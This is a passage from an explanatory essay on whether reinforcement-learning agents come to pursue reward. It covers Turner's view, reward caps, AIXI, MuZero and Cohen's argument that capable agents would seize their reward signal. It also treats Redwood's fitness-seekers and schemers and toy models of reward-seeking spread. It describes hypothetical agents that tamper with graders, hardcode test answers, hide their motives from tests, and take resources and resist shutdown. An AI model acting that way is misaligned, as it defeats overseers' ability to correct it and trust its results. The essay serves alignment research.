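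Turner has since become less attached to forecasting which shards will form. In a retrospective comment on the essay, he wrote that he no longer expected the networks themselves to be agents by nature, and that the most influential systems would probably be language models combined with tools and supporting software. He still considered the point about reward the most important thing he had written that year.

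### What follows for a capped reward

If a reward that stops rising at ten parts is treated as a utility function, it describes an agent with no use for an eleventh. Turner proposes that it instead describes a training process that stops adjusting the agent once ten parts are in the bin. Neither Turner nor Ringer discusses caps, but the difference between the two readings is easiest to see when the reward is the same whatever the agent does. In his essay, Turner expects AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a planner that maximizes reward, to be lethal unless its reward is something like a constant, because only then does it have nothing to gain. Under policy-gradient training, a constant reward makes every advantage zero and leaves the network unchanged, so an agent that wanted to fill warehouses with parts before training would still want to do so afterward.

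A capped reward is constant above its cap. If the reward stops rising at ten parts, an agent that makes at least ten in every run gets the same reward each time, so the reward no longer shapes its behavior. The cap removes the reinforcement for making more than ten parts, but it does not give the agent a desire to stop. What the agent does with material for an eleventh part depends on factors outside the reward function.

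What the agent does after the tenth part depends partly on which cue the earlier updates attached to the habit. All the reinforcement for making parts came while the bin held fewer than ten, but the network may have learned to respond to something other than the bin's contents. If it learned to load a blank whenever it sees one, the cue is still there after the tenth part, and the agent continues until the tray is empty. If it learned to respond to a count below ten, the cue disappears, and some other habit takes over. Both agents get full reward, so training does not favor either one.

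The effect of a cap also depends on exploration, because a cap can only affect the agent through rollouts that pass it. If the tray always holds exactly ten blanks, a reward of one point per part gives every possible rollout the same score whether or not it is capped at ten. Two training runs that start from the same network and make the same random choices will then produce identical agents, even though one designer asked for as many parts as possible and the other set a limit. This also weakens the worry that leads designers to use caps, because an uncapped reward doesn't by itself give the agent an unlimited goal. It reinforces the behavior that scored higher among the attempts the agent made.

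A third influence is what the network learned before reinforcement began. A language model is trained on text with many orders, recipes and instructions in which "ten" means ten, so it may already tend to stop there. A capped reward preserves that tendency, while an uncapped reward weakens it. In the earlier group of four runs, the update weakened the run that stopped at ten under the uncapped reward and strengthened it under the cap. On Turner's view, the best argument for capped rewards may be that they protect restraint the model already has, though they don't create it.

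Training the agent to stop at ten parts would take a penalty for surplus parts or a cost for materials. Even then, the updates would teach it to stop in situations like those in training, but might not make it content with ten parts elsewhere.

Turner advises researchers to stop looking for reward functions that would be safe for an agent to maximize, since he doesn't expect training to produce agents that maximize them. This advice applies to capping a reward so that an agent maximizing it would have no reason to seek more. Richard Ngo, who had made a related argument in an earlier series of essays, thought Turner went too far. He argued that better reward functions are one of the few means designers have of moving an agent toward the thinking they want, and that an agent rewarded for lying will tend to become less honest. Turner agreed that nobody should reward obviously bad behavior, but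 said he had relatively little idea how finer improvements in a reward affect an agent's values, and capping a reward is one of those finer improvements.

### A teaching signal and a thing worth having

Philosophers who use reinforcement learning to model human and animal minds have noticed the same double meaning of "reward". In textbooks, one number is both the signal the agent learns from and the thing it tries to get. The reward hypothesis that Abel and colleagues discuss concerns the second role. Paul de Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, calls the difficulty of finding anything in us that plays both roles the "puzzle of reward" in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), a talk at a symposium on philosophy and reinforcement learning.

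Reward could be the innate signal set off by food, sex or injury. That signal works well for learning, but if it is also what makes life good, then science and love are only ways to trigger it, and the best life consists of pressing a button that does the same. Reward could instead be the satisfaction of goals people acquire, such as their children's flourishing. That is worth having, but acquiring those goals seems to require a learning process with its own target. De Font-Reaulx separates the signal that trains an agent from the thing the agent pursues. On his account, a reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and tries to obtain, much as the pattern on the retina is evidence about an object's distance. Such an agent has no reason to wirehead, because pressing the button would only give it misleading evidence.

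Unlike Turner's account, this one leaves the agent with a single target. It also treats a cap on reward differently. An agent that took its reward as reliable evidence of value would learn from the flat stretch above the cap that further parts add no value, and would have a reason to be satisfied. If it knew that the designer had capped the score for convenience, it could discount the evidence, as people discount an optical illusion. De Font-Reaulx shows that, in simple settings, a standard learning rule still finds the true values if the signal is right on average. It fails if the signal is systematically off, for example when basic value lies in healthy eating and the signal tracks sugar. The account describes how a rational mind might use reward, and he offers it mainly for natural agents. It doesn't establish whether policy-gradient training produces anything similar in a network.

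### Objections and Turner's replies

Several researchers replied that Turner was correcting a mistake few people made. Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a paper on trained systems that pursue objectives of their own. In the comments on Turner's essay, van Merwijk wrote that the paper already contained the basic point, and Hubinger wrote that it explicitly said nobody knows how to make an agent optimize a specified reward. Turner had quoted sentences from reinforcement learning papers as examples of the error, and Filan defended those sentences. He argued that when a survey of the field gives the agent the job of maximizing reward, it is describing a division of labor in which people choose the reward function and the algorithm looks for a policy that scores well on it. Ngo suggested distinguishing the algorithm's target from the policy's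 target, and predicted that most researchers would give sensible answers if asked about each.

Turner responded that he still had to explain the point nearly every week, and that one respected researcher had seemingly gotten it wrong after discussing the essay with him. He also described a talk in which Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio argued that trained policies will by default maximize reward. A commenter thought one of them might have been talking about the training process and the other about the policy, and Turner reported that Bengio later seemed to retreat somewhat. How common the view was matters little to whether it is mistaken. Filan and Ngo grant Turner's central distinction in their defense, since a process that searches for high-scoring policies can find one that does not aim for a high score.

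The objection about scope weakened the argument more, and Turner accepted much of it. Byrnes preferred "will not necessarily" to "will not". In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a learned model of the world. Charlie Steiner had proposed an experiment that shows how much the algorithm might matter. An agent does a simple task in a small grid world, then an automatic system sets buttons elsewhere in the grid, and their pattern determines the reward. The system matches the buttons to the agent's performance 99% of the time. Steiner predicted that an agent trained by plain gradient descent would do the task and never touch the buttons, provided that random tampering usually lowered its reward. He expected a sizable fraction of planning agents to learn to set the buttons themselves.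 Turner said these sounded like predictions he would make too.

One critic has said that Turner's claim covers a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents. That seems wrong about training methods, since PPO and GRPO, both common in training language models, are policy-gradient methods. But a language model can plan, adapt and reason about its grader within a single rollout, whatever algorithm trained it.

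Another reply, posted on LessWrong in May 2023, argues from the motives of the people who build agents. Researchers want high reward and redesign algorithms, networks and training data until they get it, so a method whose policies settled for something else would lose out. The post's author guessed that Dreamer, an algorithm designed to score well across many different tasks, would produce something closer to a true reward maximizer than the agents of Langosco and colleagues, which only had to be good enough to study. Turner answered that this human pressure was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. The argument shows that developers will push for higher scores, but a policy can reach high scores from many motives. The argument is more troubling for caps, because developers who prize performance may raise or remove a cap once they see that it holds their agents back.

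Wei Dai, another commenter on Turner's essay, described how an agent might come to want reward. If a curious agent could see its reward as a number among its inputs, it would notice the number and might ask itself whether to try to increase it. Even if its answer were no, a slight change toward yes would raise its score, and training should favor that change. Pope replied that training cannot favor an answer the agent never tries. Matthew Gray pointed out that if the network contains even a faint tendency of this kind, the gradient will strengthen it. Turner thought that simpler habits would usually be producing the rewarded actions already, so the updates would add little.

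Turner has acknowledged that language models strengthen Gray's position. In a December 2025 note, he wrote that he had not appreciated in 2022 that these models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins. He withdrew his argument that reward-seeking would have to start early in training, before the agent had the concept of reward, and he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did. His other reasons are that a model may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AI systems seek reward and come to act it out, and that it would probably be easy to make a model prioritize reward by telling it to.

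He still holds that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, and that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals. He also distinguished reward optimization from *specification gaming*, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Because such behavior is commonly called reward hacking, people may see it as proof that models want reward, but he thinks almost all the known cases are specification gaming. He predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a system that chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and that tries to influence the reward signal itself. This is a demanding standard, since a model that cared a good deal about its grader's verdict but left the grading process alone would not meet it. Højmark,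 Scheurer and colleagues (2026) have since tried to measure this weaker motive in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

A commenter on Turner's note asked whether the shape of the reward might explain why current models stop short of maximizing it. Coding tasks usually give a pass or a fail, whereas a score that could always go higher might teach models to maximize it. On Turner's account, such a score would keep strengthening whatever led a model to go further. Whether the model came to care about the score would depend on how often it was thinking about the score when it went further.

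## The view that capable agents come to pursue reward

The standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, as quoted by Abel and colleagues, describes a reinforcement learning agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". Turner argues that statements like this confuse a training signal with a motive. Other researchers think the description will be literally true of capable agents, for three reasons. Some agents choose their actions by predicting reward. Training can also produce a process inside a policy that learns from reward as the policy runs. Finally, an agent trained on many different tasks could need only one aim, reward, because it works in all of them.

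### The reward hypothesis

The textbook's description draws on the reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004. A later and bolder claim, "reward is enough", is that intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximization of reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out when Sutton's hypothesis is true. A reward signal can represent someone's preferences among possible courses of events only if those preferences meet five conditions. Four come from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over from one time step to the next.

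These conditions rule out some ordinary attitudes to risk. Many people would pay more to raise their chance of a prize from 99% to 100% than from 10% to 11%. The two improvements are worth the same to an agent that maximizes expected reward.

Since the hypothesis concerns only how to write a goal down, the case for reward-seeking has to rest on how agents work.

### Agents that plan over predicted reward

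The purest example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter devised and that *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) reviews. At each step it considers every computer program that could be generating what it observes, including its rewards. It discards the programs that conflict with its experience so far and gives each of the others a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that simpler explanations count for more. It then works out how much reward each possible plan would bring on average and takes the first action of the best one. In symbols, the action at step $k$ is

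$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $o$ and $r$ are observations and rewards, $m$ is the last step, and $q$ runs over the programs, of length $\ell(q)$, that would produce that whole history. The rewards stand inside the rule that picks the action. In the policy gradient, they appear only in the update that changes the policy afterward.

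Shane Legg and Hutter make the assumption explicit in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, where the agent's goal is to maximize reward, "so in a sense its goal is fixed". They measure intelligence by the reward an agent would collect across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, although other agents can beat it in particular environments. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and measuring intelligence by reward can't show that intelligent systems will want reward.

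Practical planners exist, however. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that learns to play games without being given the rules. MuZero converts its observations into an internal state. For any action it might take, it predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward. From each state it also predicts which moves look promising and how much reward is still to come, called the *value*. It uses these predictions to search possible sequences of moves, running 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games, and favors the moves explored most. Training then adjusts the predictions to match the rewards received and the moves the search favored. MuZero matched a predecessor that had been given the rules of Go, chess and shogi, and it beat the best earlier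 agent in 42 of 57 Atari games.

*Value learning* does without the imagined moves. In its best-known form, Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step it makes the correction

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

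which moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. If the workshop agent learned this way under a reward capped at ten, with no discounting, its estimate for making another part would be 4 with six parts in the bin and 0 with ten, the same as for stopping.

These agents behave differently when the reward changes. Suppose the workshop posts a notice that from tomorrow bolts will earn points and parts will earn nothing. A planner whose model includes the notice predicts no reward for parts and switches to bolts at once. The Q-learner's stored estimates still favor parts until enough unrewarded work has lowered them. A policy trained without any prediction of reward also continues with parts until further training weakens the habit. The planner therefore pursues reward in the full sense, while the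 Q-learner acts on a record of past rewards and the plain policy acts on habits formed by those rewards.

Turner accepts that AIXI maximizes reward, but he resists extending the point to programs like MuZero. Most of their search never reaches the end of the game, so it relies on the learned value, which may have come to track something that correlated with winning in the past. He would call such an agent reward-driven if most of its skill came from searching over reward itself. The evidence from MuZero is mixed. Longer search brought large gains in Go. In Atari the gains leveled off at around 100 simulations, and the program played well with only one, which Schrittwieser and colleagues took as a sign that the network had absorbed the benefits of search. Turner's critics reply that the value estimates come from reward, and that more search corrects their errors. This is convincing for a board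 game, where search can in principle reach the end, but less so for an agent in the open world, which can't try everything and can't undo many of its actions.

A planner that targets reward can either predict the reward signal it will receive, or predict what will happen and score that with its current reward function. Suppose the workshop agent could reprogram the grader to give full marks for an empty bin. If it predicts its future signal, it would expect ten points from this plan, but if it applies its current reward function, it would score the plan zero because the bin would be empty. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend the second design because it removes the incentive to rewrite the reward function.

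People are a difficult case for both sides. They plan with rich models of the world, yet many say they would refuse the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give them a simulated life of perfect pleasures. Some defenders of the view that capable agents come to pursue reward reply that people do pursue it but predict it crudely, by imagining a few vivid outcomes such as a grieving family, and that a more capable planner would pursue it more strictly. This is a conjecture, and the refusals fit Turner's account at least as well.

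### A learner inside the trained policy

PPO and GRPO do not add a planner to a language model, but training can produce a policy that does its own learning. In a 2024 online discussion, one of Turner's critics illustrated this with two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs, trained by REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If the designer then swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly reverses the habit, and the same thing happens at the next swap. The designer then trains a recurrent network, which has a memory, giving it the history of its pulls and rewards as input and swapping the levers from time to time. If the designer freezes this network's parameters after training and swaps the levers again, it pulls the wrong one a few times, gets no reward, and switches to the other.

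Suppose a network chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the levers swap about once in a thousand pulls. After a long run of rewards, four failures in a row leave only about a 30% chance that the levers have swapped, and a fifth raises it to about 63%, so the best policy is to change levers after the fifth. Training pushes the network toward this behavior, although the training algorithm does not represent levers or swaps. Similarly, evolution does not plan, but it produced people who do. On this argument, the fact that REINFORCE or PPO does not itself plan for reward is little evidence about whether the systems it trains do.

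The example shows that a trained policy can use information about reward, but it leaves open whether reward is the policy's goal. The same critic pointed out that a very simple rule, which repeats the last pull while it has been producing reward and otherwise switches, can replace the whole calculation. A network that follows this rule contains little that resembles a goal. The displayed reward also always matched the reward used in training, so the experiment can't show which one the network would follow if they differed.

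The example also depends on two conditions that language model training only partly meets. The network could see its reward, and the source of reward kept changing, so the network got more reward by adapting. In the simplest form of GRPO training, the model never sees its score. A coding agent that runs tests partway through its work comes closer to seeing it, since a failing test suggests that the score will be low. But the agent has good reason to change course when a test fails, whether it pursues reward or cares only about working code.

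Language models can also learn from scores without any change to their parameters. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had models attempt a task, scored each attempt, and then asked for another with the earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt. The tasks included creative writing, simulated science experiments and the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24. Answers improved as the record grew, and the method outperformed others in which the model criticizes its own work in words. Leaving out the scores or shortening the record made the results worse. However, the researchers labeled the scores "Reward" in the prompt and told the models to try something different or build on their highest-scoring attempts. They showed that language models can pursue a score when asked, an ability a reward-seeker would need, but did not test whether models do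 so unasked.

### One rule for every task

An agent trained on coding, arithmetic and customer service could acquire a separate motive for each task, or a single rule of working out what earns reward and doing that. Training would reinforce this rule in every task where it works, and the rule would also apply to tasks that training never included. Michael Cohen, who studied AI safety at Oxford, gives the example of an agent that plays a series of new video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few plays of each game finding out what earns points and the rest earning them. Cohen asks whether an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

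In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) develop this into an argument that a capable agent would take control of its reward signal. Cohen and Hutter give an example in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits two explanations equally well: reward equals the number on the box, or reward equals the number the camera sees. A capable agent would notice both and look for an easy way to tell them apart, such as holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, and the agent would then try to control what the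 camera sees.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out the six assumptions behind this argument and how each could fail.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. A chess program has no need to, because its task never changes. Cohen replies that much valuable work requires finding out on the job what counts as success. He also thinks that an agent that settles too early on one explanation, as the CoinRun agent did, will be less capable for it.
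2. The agent plans rationally when it is uncertain and understands what a test is worth. Cohen concedes that this need not hold, since he has designed an agent that violates it. He expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it unless designers take special care.
3. The agent does not start with a strong preference for the intended explanation. A chess agent would, because "winning earns reward" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth that simulates chess. But an agent whose job already requires it to understand cameras and computers can easily form the other explanation. Designers could cover the camera during training and press a button to mark those rewards as false. The agent might then conclude that the camera's number counts whenever nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks it worth studying whether many such complications could make the unwanted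 explanation too elaborate for the agent to consider.
4. Testing costs little. This fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because a test would take up much of the time it cares about.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it control of its reward. Designers could try to remove all such actions by sealing the agent in a room with its operator, letting it produce only text, and counting only the reward it receives before the operator leaves. Anything useful it did would then have to pass through the operator's understanding.
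6. A much more capable agent wins a contest against weaker opponents if winning is possible. One reply is that other AI systems could stand guard. Cohen answers that, if they too wanted control of their rewards, the stronger agent could offer to secure it for them in exchange for staying out of the way.

The argument depends most on the third assumption, which may be harder to satisfy than it looks in the magic box example. The paper test refutes the first explanation only if the agent already treats whatever number reaches it as its goal. An agent that wanted the world to go well, and took the number as evidence of that, would learn from the test that paper can fool the camera. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne are right that no observation can refute the idea that the signal itself was the goal, but no observation can force an agent to want the signal either. The agent's initial goals depend on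 its design and training.

Cohen replies to Turner's essay that this difference is partly one of wording. Saying that an agent just wants to win at chess, he argues, is the same as saying it is certain that reward comes from winning. Agents that learn on the job need to be less certain, because they have to learn what they are supposed to achieve from some observation, and they can interfere with that observation. For a chatbot, the observation might be a user typing that an answer is perfect. The argument is strongest for agents that keep learning from feedback after deployment, and weaker for a frozen model that follows written instructions and never sees a score.

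Cohen also answers Turner's comparison with evolution. He says evolution is slow and can act only on lives that people have actually lived. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate situations in which an agent's substitute goal no longer leads to reward (in evolution's case, a world with sperm banks) and correct the agent in advance. Policy-gradient training of the kind described earlier cannot do this, but designers can partly make up for it by building many varied training environments.

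### What a ceiling on reward means to such an agent

If a policy is made of habits, a cap on reward stops training from reinforcing anything above the cap. A planner takes the cap into account when it chooses what to do. If the reward is capped at ten parts, it predicts no extra reward for making an eleventh. Go programs that plan by search show a pass/fail reward affecting choices in the same way. Their reward for a win is the same whether the margin is half a point or fifty, so they choose moves that make winning more likely, regardless of the margin. They became known for giving up territory when ahead to make victory safer and for taking large risks when behind.

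An agent that cares about the probability of success has no natural stopping point. Suppose the workshop agent gets 1 if the bin holds at least ten sound parts and 0 otherwise, and each part has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw. Ten parts pass about 60% of the time, eleven 90%, twelve 98% and thirteen 99.7%. With twenty parts the chance of falling short is about one in two billion, and a twenty-first would still reduce it. Unless making parts lowers the reward, a planner that maximizes expected reward keeps making them, although the reward can never exceed 1. If each part subtracted 0.05 from the reward, the planner would stop at twelve. With a set-point reward at ten sound parts, an eleventh part would raise the average distance from that target from 0.5 to about 0.69, so the agent would do better to inspect the parts it has.

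Cohen's imagined agent behaves the same way on a larger scale. Its reward lies between 0 and 1, yet he expects it to act if it can raise its chance of keeping the maximum for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. It would take over resources to guard against comets and against people who might switch it off, because its reward includes no penalty for using energy. It would do this without any special preference for certainty, since once its reward is at the maximum, it can gain only by raising the probability of staying there.

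A capped reward therefore limits only the score that a reward-seeking planner can aim for. How much the planner would do to keep its score at the maximum depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent concerned only with the next hour would try to take over the world. He adds that the one-hour limit is only as reliable as the clock that enforces it, since the agent might find it worthwhile to break the clock before the hour is up.

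## The view that training selects among several motives

An agent that cares only about its score for the next hour and an agent that wants permanent control of the workshop can both make ten parts in a shift and earn the maximum score. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, proposed the *behavioral selection model* for predicting which motives training will produce. The model treats both Turner's claim that reward only builds habits and the opposite claim that capable agents come to pursue reward as describing possible outcomes, and it is a way of working out how training selects between them.

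The candidate motives are *cognitive patterns*, computations inside the network that affect the agent's behavior. A pattern can be as narrow as a tendency to load any blank in view or as broad as reasoning about what earns high marks. A pattern gains influence when the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it.

### From an action to influence in deployment

A coding agent's reward might be the share of tests its program passes plus a reward model's score for its answer. Mallen and Shlegeris draw the consequences of such an agent's actions as a causal graph, with arrows running from causes to effects. The actions affect the test results and the score, which together determine the reward. The reward determines the update, which affects how much influence the pattern that produced the actions will have in *deployment*, when developers put the agent to work. That influence can lead to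 things further along the graph, such as long-term power.

A pattern is *fit* to the extent that its actions in training increase its own influence in deployment. A pattern that aims only at passing tests is not fully fit, because it loses influence to one that also seeks a high score from the reward model. Even a sincere wish to write correct code is not fully fit if some tests wrongly reject correct programs. Three families of motive can be fully fit.

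- *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment, or something just before it in the graph such as reward, as an end in itself.
- *Schemers* want something that lies beyond influence, usually long-term power for a goal of their own, and seek high scores because these keep them in place.
- *Kludges* are mixtures of drives aimed at earlier points in the graph that happen to add up to the best-scoring behavior. A coding agent might have one drive to write expected answers into its programs and another to praise the user.

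On a task with a faulty test, a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge all give the answer that the test accepts. They earn the same reward, so developers can't distinguish them by their training scores. They would behave differently if there were an unguarded way for the agent to overwrite its own score. A fitness-seeker that wants reward would use it, a schemer would leave it alone if using it risked exposure, and a kludge might not notice it.

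The family that emerges therefore depends on something other than the score. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Mallen suggests that a single goal that applies everywhere, which both fitness-seekers and schemers have, may be an advantage. A schemer also needs to reason that it should stop seeking high scores when they no longer serve its long-term goal. Training never uses that reasoning, so Mallen thinks it may disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. This is plausible for a network with separate machinery for the unused reasoning, but less convincing for a language model, which could reach the same conclusion from general knowledge when needed.

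The argument also depends on training selecting strongly enough for small differences in fitness to matter, and Mallen acknowledges that nobody knows how close trained models come to maximal fitness. Designers can also make better motives fitter. In *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model in the training prompt that gaming the tests is acceptable, so a model that only follows instructions can score as well as one that seeks reward.

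### Varieties of fitness-seeker

Fitness-seekers can have motives other than reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) describes a family of motives "centered on performing well in training and evaluations". Mallen's January essay separates three idealized members. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward for the current episode, which he defines as all the actions that share a reward. A *return-on-the-action seeker* wants a high value for whatever number reinforces its current action, and does not care about the actions before or after. These two behave alike in most language model training, which gives a single reward at the end, but they behave differently if different steps earn different rewards. A *deployment influence seeker* wants to be the pattern that controls the model's behavior after training, and would give up reward to achieve that.

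Mallen proposes *honest tests* to catch some of these motives. Developers truthfully offer the agent full control of its own training inside an isolated container and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. In theory, a reward-on-the-episode seeker would do so, even though this gives it away, because it doesn't care what happens afterward. An influence-seeker would behave well to avoid removal. Whether the test reveals a motive therefore depends partly on how far ahead the agent looks. Mallen warns that the agent may not believe the offer, and that developers who keep training away the motives they catch may end up with an agent that hides its motives.

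Mallen also describes how a limit in the training process could enter the motive itself. PPO, for example, limits how far one update can move an action's probability, typically to about 20%. Above some level, therefore, more reward brings no more reinforcement, and a pattern that gambled for enormous rewards would be taking risks for reward that brings no extra reinforcement. Mallen thinks this could favor patterns that aim directly at influence. He also finds it quite plausible that a pattern would still care about reward, but through a bounded function that flattens at high values, in which case an uncapped reward would have produced a limited aim. He offers this conjecture in a footnote, and it requires the agent to have met such gambles often enough in training for the difference to matter.

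### How fast a rare motive can spread

The behavioral selection model identifies which motives are fit but not how quickly one displaces another. *Physics of RL* (2026), a LessWrong essay, provides a toy model of how quickly this happens. The toy model sorts every rollout by whether it contains reasoning about how to get reward. The essay defines reward-seekers as models that want reward either for its own sake or for some further purpose, so the term includes schemers as well as fitness-seekers. OpenAI's definition is equally broad and includes a model that tries to please its grader only to protect some other objective.

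Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout is reward-seeking. Let $s$ be the average reward of such rollouts, the *reward-seeking skill*, and $\ell$ the average reward of the rest, the *local skill*, which consists of habits that work in one environment. The expected reward is

$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

Raising $p$ by a small amount raises $J$ by $s-\ell$ times that amount, so everything depends on the *skill gap* $s-\ell$. Training adjusts the log-odds of $p$, written $z$, and a small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. A gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore gives

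$$\Delta z = \eta\,p(1-p)(s-\ell), \qquad \Delta p \approx \eta\,p^2(1-p)^2(s-\ell)$$

Suppose that the share $p$ of rollouts that are reward-seeking is 1%, and that these earn 0.6 on average while the others earn 0.3. The overall average is 0.303. With a step size of 1, the log-odds rise by $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.3$, or about 0.003, and $p$ goes from 1% to 1.003%. The change is small because reward-seeking rollouts are rare, even though they earn twice as much. If both averages stayed fixed, $p$ would take about 360 steps to reach one half from 1%, and about 3,400 from 0.1%.

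But in the toy model each skill also improves in proportion to how often the agent uses it, up to a perfect score. The agent uses local skill 99% of the time. If $p$ and the two skills have the same learning rate, the first step raises local skill from 0.3 to about 0.35 and barely changes the reward-seeking skill. Local skill overtakes it on the sixth step, when $p$ is still only 1.01%, and from then on training slowly reduces $p$. In a single environment, reward-seeking becomes dominant only if it has a large initial advantage and local skill improves slowly, or if the reward-seeking skill improves very fast.

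### Why variety favors a motive that transfers

Suppose the agent trains in many environments at once, and working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them. In the toy model, a gain in $p$ in one environment also raises $p$ in the others, so $p$ receives more of these increases when there are more environments.

Continuing the example, suppose that each environment passes on half of its gain in log-odds to every other environment, that local skill doesn't transfer, and that reward-seeking skill stays at 0.6. With 200 environments, $p$ grows about a hundred times faster than with one, and reaches about 6% by the time local skill overtakes reward-seeking skill. With 400 environments, $p$ passes 90% before local skill catches up, because each increase in $p$ makes reward-seeking rollouts more common, which speeds up the next increase.

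*Physics of RL* uses the term *critical diversity* for the number of environments at which reward-seeking takes over. This number is larger when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. In the example, a starting probability ten times lower requires roughly ten times as many environments. The essay also simulates up to 10,000 environments as points in a space, where transfer weakens with distance. More variety still led to more reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking had a skill advantage on average and transferred no worse than local skills. The simulation rescales the distances to bring the thresholds into a manageable range, so only the slope of the line is very informative, not the number of environments.

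The essay acknowledges its simplifications. It treats reward-seeking as one quantity that a rollout either has or lacks, adds up the transfers between environments, and assumes that getting better at a task by ordinary means does not help a reward-seeker do the same task. The last assumption is especially doubtful, since an agent that wants a high score for its program still has to write the program. The essay suggests testing the model on small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and the transfer by hand, because too many things vary in an existing large training run.

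Readers objected that the model ignores the resources each motive uses. One argued that if a single general motive can replace many separate skills, training should arrive at it however rare it is at first, because it achieves the same performance with fewer resources. If the motive still needs a local skill in every environment, it uses extra resources and training should not learn it. Which case applies probably varies with the task. Knowing that the grader counts parts doesn't teach the workshop agent to run the machine, but knowing that only the tests matter could save a coding agent the work of finding a general solution.

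The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments and has nothing to do with reward. Varied training environments favor whatever transfers between them, including a wish to do what the user asks. Reward-seeking can be favored over that wish only if graders make the kind of mistakes that Christiano pointed out to Turner. Another commenter imagined a health assistant with a reward based on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The assistant could force the user to exercise without ever reasoning about its reward, so a low $p$ doesn't make an agent safe.

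### What a ceiling does to the contest

*Physics of RL* does not discuss caps or pass marks, but its equation implies that they can stop the share of reward-seeking rollouts, $p$, from changing. This is an inference from a toy model, and no experiment described here confirms it. Under a pass/fail reward, once local habits pass every time, reward-seeking rollouts cannot do better, so the skill gap is at most zero. If reward-seeking rollouts also pass every time, the gap is zero and $p$ stays where it is, whether that is 1% or 60%. A cap on the total reward has the same effect when every rollout reaches it.

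Under an uncapped reward, the gap may never close for good, because an agent that thinks about the grader may always find a way to score a little higher. GRPO's normalization makes the difference between capped and uncapped rewards larger by turning even a small, consistent gap into a full-sized update.

A cap on reward can protect restraint that a model already has. Similarly, an easy pass mark can protect a model's wish to help if the model reaches the maximum reward quickly. The same pass mark would also preserve reward-seeking if a model with that motive reached the maximum first.

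Training can keep selecting among motives for several reasons. If ordinary methods solve only some of the tasks, a motive that leads to cheating can keep earning more reward. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), for example, honest attempts pass 80% of the time and a cheating solution always passes. If cheating is rare at first, the policy learns the honest solution, but with enough further training it shifts to cheating. A penalty for long answers also favors whichever motive needs fewer words, even if the motives otherwise earn equal reward. And developers are likely to replace tasks that a model always passes with harder ones.

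A more surprising exception involves motives that earn exactly the same reward. In the two-way model they keep their proportions, but Geodesic adds a third pattern that fails at the task. Each pattern's update is then its advantage multiplied by its probability. Suppose that 90% of attempts come from a pattern that always fails, 6% from a wish to help and 4% from a wish for reward, and that both wishes always lead to a pass. Both wishes have an advantage of 0.9, but the first update strengthens the wish to help by 0.054 and the wish for reward by 0.036. The more common motive therefore makes up a growing share of the passing attempts, as the table shows.

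| Share of all attempts that pass | Passes due to the wish to help | Passes due to the wish for reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 69% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 18% |
| 99% | 92% | 8% |

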